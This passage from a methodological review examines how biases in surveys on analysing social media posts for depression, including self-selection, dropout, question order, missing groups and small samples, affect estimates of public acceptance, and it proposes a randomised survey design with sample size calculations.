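Suppose that 5% of the people who saw a survey's adverts responded, and that 44% of them would consent, compared with 30% of those who did not respond. The survey would then overstate willingness by 0.95 × 14, or about 13 points. This error is larger than the 8 points by which chance alone could plausibly have shifted Ford and colleagues' result, and recruiting more volunteers in the same way would not reduce it. Nobody can calculate the real error, because nobody knows how many people saw the adverts.

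Pavarini and colleagues could at least count the people who left partway through. About 37% of boys and 31% of players overall stopped between the first question and the last. If everyone who left would have rejected the tracking service, acceptance would have been about 34% instead of half. If they would all have accepted it, the figure would have been 66%. Most of them probably left because they were bored or busy, since they dropped out gradually and not at any particular scene, so the true figure is unlikely to be near either extreme.

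### What was in the news

The Cambridge Analytica scandal broke in the second month of Ford and colleagues' survey and probably lowered willingness. Cliffe and Dutta, in a National Elf Service commentary, thought it could have influenced answers "quite dramatically". But the scandal can't be the main reason for low acceptance, because McStay's survey took place more than two years earlier and only 39% of its respondents accepted emotion recognition in any form.

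Goetzen and colleagues suspect that the pandemic also raised acceptance. Pavarini's team stopped collecting data on 1 March 2020, three weeks before the first British lockdown, so the teenagers' answers don't include any such effect. Nearly all the results in the table also predate the spread of AI chatbots, which may have changed what people expect of software that analyses their writing.

### Which question came first

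Ford and colleagues asked people whether they supported the software before asking whether they would consent themselves. People who said yes to the first question may have wanted to be consistent and said yes again, which would make the gap between support and consent look smaller than it is. Or they may have felt freer to decline after supporting a good cause, which would make the gap look larger.

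The only direct comment on question order comes from a study on a different topic, *Toward developing adolescent-centered machine learning methods to detect depression*. Researchers interviewed Latino adolescents in an American city about how emotional and physical symptoms of depression might show on social media. They always asked about the two kinds of symptom in the same order, and thought this had probably made the answers look more alike. If the same applies to Ford and colleagues' questions, the real gap between support in principle and consent to the use of one's own data is wider than 16 points.

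What participants discuss or see first can also affect their later answers. The 2015 focus groups discussed privacy before monitoring, which probably made participants more cautious, though most still accepted monitoring. In the teenagers' game, players were offered tracking after a scene in which the doctor had told the player's school about the risk of depression. Some players may have rejected the service because of that scene. Others had just accepted help from a teacher or friends, which may have made the offer more attractive.

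### Assuming that it works, and having to choose

Ford and colleagues asked respondents to imagine software "shown to work well". This wording probably raised support, though it may have put off people who worry more about intrusion than about mistakes. The researchers could have measured its effect by giving half the respondents a realistic error rate, for example that fewer than half the people flagged would have a disorder.

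Ford's survey also had no "not sure" option, while Pew's did. That may explain some of the difference between Ford's 60% and Pew's 27%, but not all of it. If Pew's undecided respondents had split in the same proportions as the others, 38% would have found monitoring acceptable. Even if all of them had said yes, the figure would have been 54%. The remaining difference could come from the country, the sample, the assumption that the software works, or the purpose of the monitoring. Ford's respondents were considering adverts for charities, while Pew's were considering a platform that looks for people at risk.

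Leaving out the "don't know" answers has a smaller effect in McStay's survey, where fewer people were undecided. It raises acceptance from 39% to 44%.

People can give contradictory answers even when a survey offers a middle option. The young people in *The steps that young people and suicide prevention professionals think* could choose "neither agree nor disagree", yet at least two agreed both that companies should use AI to identify users at risk and that doing so is unethical. They had 158 statements to consider, so some may have answered without much thought.

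McStay and colleagues show a better way to word such surveys. For each use of emotional AI in their 2022 survey, they tested both positive and negative themes. This lets researchers see whether people hold a steady view or agree with whichever statement they read.

### Imagining a service nobody has used

Most respondents had never knowingly encountered the practice they were judging. Bakir and colleagues say informed views on emotion profiling are hard to obtain because it is abstract and complex, so their focus groups heard a story set in everyday places and saw both a good and a bad outcome of each technology. Pavarini's team built the game for a similar reason. In a separate test, they found that it engaged British adolescents more and gave them more insight than a written survey of the same scenario. This makes the players' answers better informed, but they might not make the same choices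 in real life.

Experiencing monitoring can make people warier of it. Adults in the 2015 focus groups mostly liked the idea of a psychiatrist following their posts, but they were only imagining it. *Testing a Dashboard Intervention for Tracking Digital Social Media Activity* (2025) describes a study of adolescents at risk of suicide whose therapists were monitoring their social media. The adolescents worried about the balance between privacy and safety, and some said they might be less likely to seek support from others online.

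People's experience of platforms may also lower their expectations. *Online Safety When Considering Self-Harm and Suicide-Related Content* (2025) reports that young people and policy makers had little faith in platforms' existing safety tools, partly because they had reported something and nothing had happened. A platform that asked them to trust a new system for detecting risk would have to overcome this distrust.

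### Small numbers

Chance matters most in the smallest groups. Of the 43 young people asked whether companies should use AI to identify users at risk, 67% agreed. With a random sample of that size, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 53% to 81%.

The same problem affects Ford and colleagues' finding that 70% of people aged 16 to 24 would consent. The percentages reported for this group are consistent with only 20 people answering, 14 of whom said yes, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 50% to 90%. In Pavarini's far larger study of people aged 16 to 18, about half accepted tracking. The two studies covered different services, but teenagers may be less enthusiastic than the smaller survey suggests.

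Cliffe and Dutta point out that Ford and colleagues did not report a power calculation, which estimates how many people a study needs to have a good chance of detecting a difference of a given size. Without one, readers can easily mistake a study too small to find a difference for evidence that there is none.

### Who is missing

**People under 16.** Ford and colleagues and Pavarini's team both accepted respondents from the age of 16. Smith and colleagues explain that the emergency department study excluded everyone under 18. Depression typically begins in adolescence, so a monitoring service would have good reason to include younger teenagers, but there is little evidence of what they want. Parents might also have to consent for them, and no survey in the table asked about that.

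People who don't use social media have no posts to analyse, but the results of monitoring can still affect them. Online surveys miss people without internet access, who according to Bakir and colleagues are likely to be older. Ford and colleagues had only one respondent over 65. In McStay's survey, two-thirds of people in that age group rejected emotion recognition, so leaving out older people probably makes the public look more accepting than it is.

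People in acute crisis are probably underrepresented, because the emergency department team did not approach patients with severe illness and someone in crisis is unlikely to fill in a long questionnaire. Yet individual-level detection might help or harm these people most. They could be more or less willing than people who have recovered, and their views may change from week to week. Asking people in advance what they would want in a crisis would help, much as patients can record their wishes about future treatment.

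People with reasons to avoid attention are unlikely to answer an advert for a study about data sharing. Researchers who interviewed Latino adolescents did not ask to see their social media feeds, partly because some of the families were undocumented immigrants. A system that identifies people from their posts could pose a risk to these families that most survey respondents never have to consider.

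The evidence leaves out most of the world. The surveys in the table all come from the UK or the US, and a survey of 43 young people, left out of the table because it was so small, comes from Australia. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of attitudes to AI in general and found a wider spread, with the US accounting for 28.3%, Germany for 9.6%, the UK for 9.2% and China for 8.4%. Outside the English-speaking countries, the evidence about analysing posts for mental health consists mainly of the Swiss focus groups, the replies from Weibo users, and European requests for data that had little to do with mental health. Attitudes may well differ where people trust their government more, or where an employer or insurer could legally use the results.

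### A better test

The simplest improvement would be to change one word at random. Half the respondents would answer the first question below and half the second:

- Would you find it acceptable for a university to analyse people's public posts for signs of depression?
- Would you find it acceptable for a university to analyse your public posts for signs of depression?

Any difference beyond chance would then be due to whose posts the question was about. Each group could afterwards answer the other group's question. Comparing answers to the same question when it came first and when it came second would measure the effect of order, and each person's pair of answers would show whether they supported the analysis but refused it for their own posts. Asking a third group whether they would agree to the analysis of their posts would show how much of the gap Ford and colleagues found came from asking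 for consent rather than approval.

The number of people needed in each group is roughly

n = 7.85 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two expected shares. The 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. For 60% against 44%, n is about 150. For a five-point difference near 50%, it is about 1,600. The 160 people who answered Ford and colleagues' first question would have made two groups of 80, large enough to detect only a gap of about 22 points.

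Testing explanations for the gap takes more people. To find out whether a 16-point gap for a platform disappears when a health service does the analysis, researchers would need about 1,200 people in four groups of 300. They need this many because they are comparing two gaps, each with its own margin of error. Such experiments are uncommon. Biały and colleagues found that nearly 60% of studies of attitudes to AI used surveys, but only 12.4% used survey experiments.

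Researchers should draw the sample from a random list of addresses, give people the option to reply by post or telephone, and report how many declined. They should offer a "not sure" answer and tell respondents who would analyse the posts and how often the software is wrong. They should also invite enough people who have experienced depression to analyse them separately, then give each of their answers less weight in the national figure.

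Repeating the survey every year or two, with the same wording and sampling method, would show whether opinion had changed. A new sample of about 1,600 people each time would be enough to detect a shift of five percentage points. If a scandal broke during the fieldwork, researchers would have an earlier result to compare with.

At the end, the researchers should ask every respondent for access to their posts, to check whether they do what they said they would. This should include people who had said no, because some may change their minds once they know who is asking and what will happen to the data. The researchers should count refusals, unanswered requests and failed uploads separately, and let people withdraw later. They would need to explain from the start that a real request might follow, even though this could put off some of the people whose refusals they most need to count.
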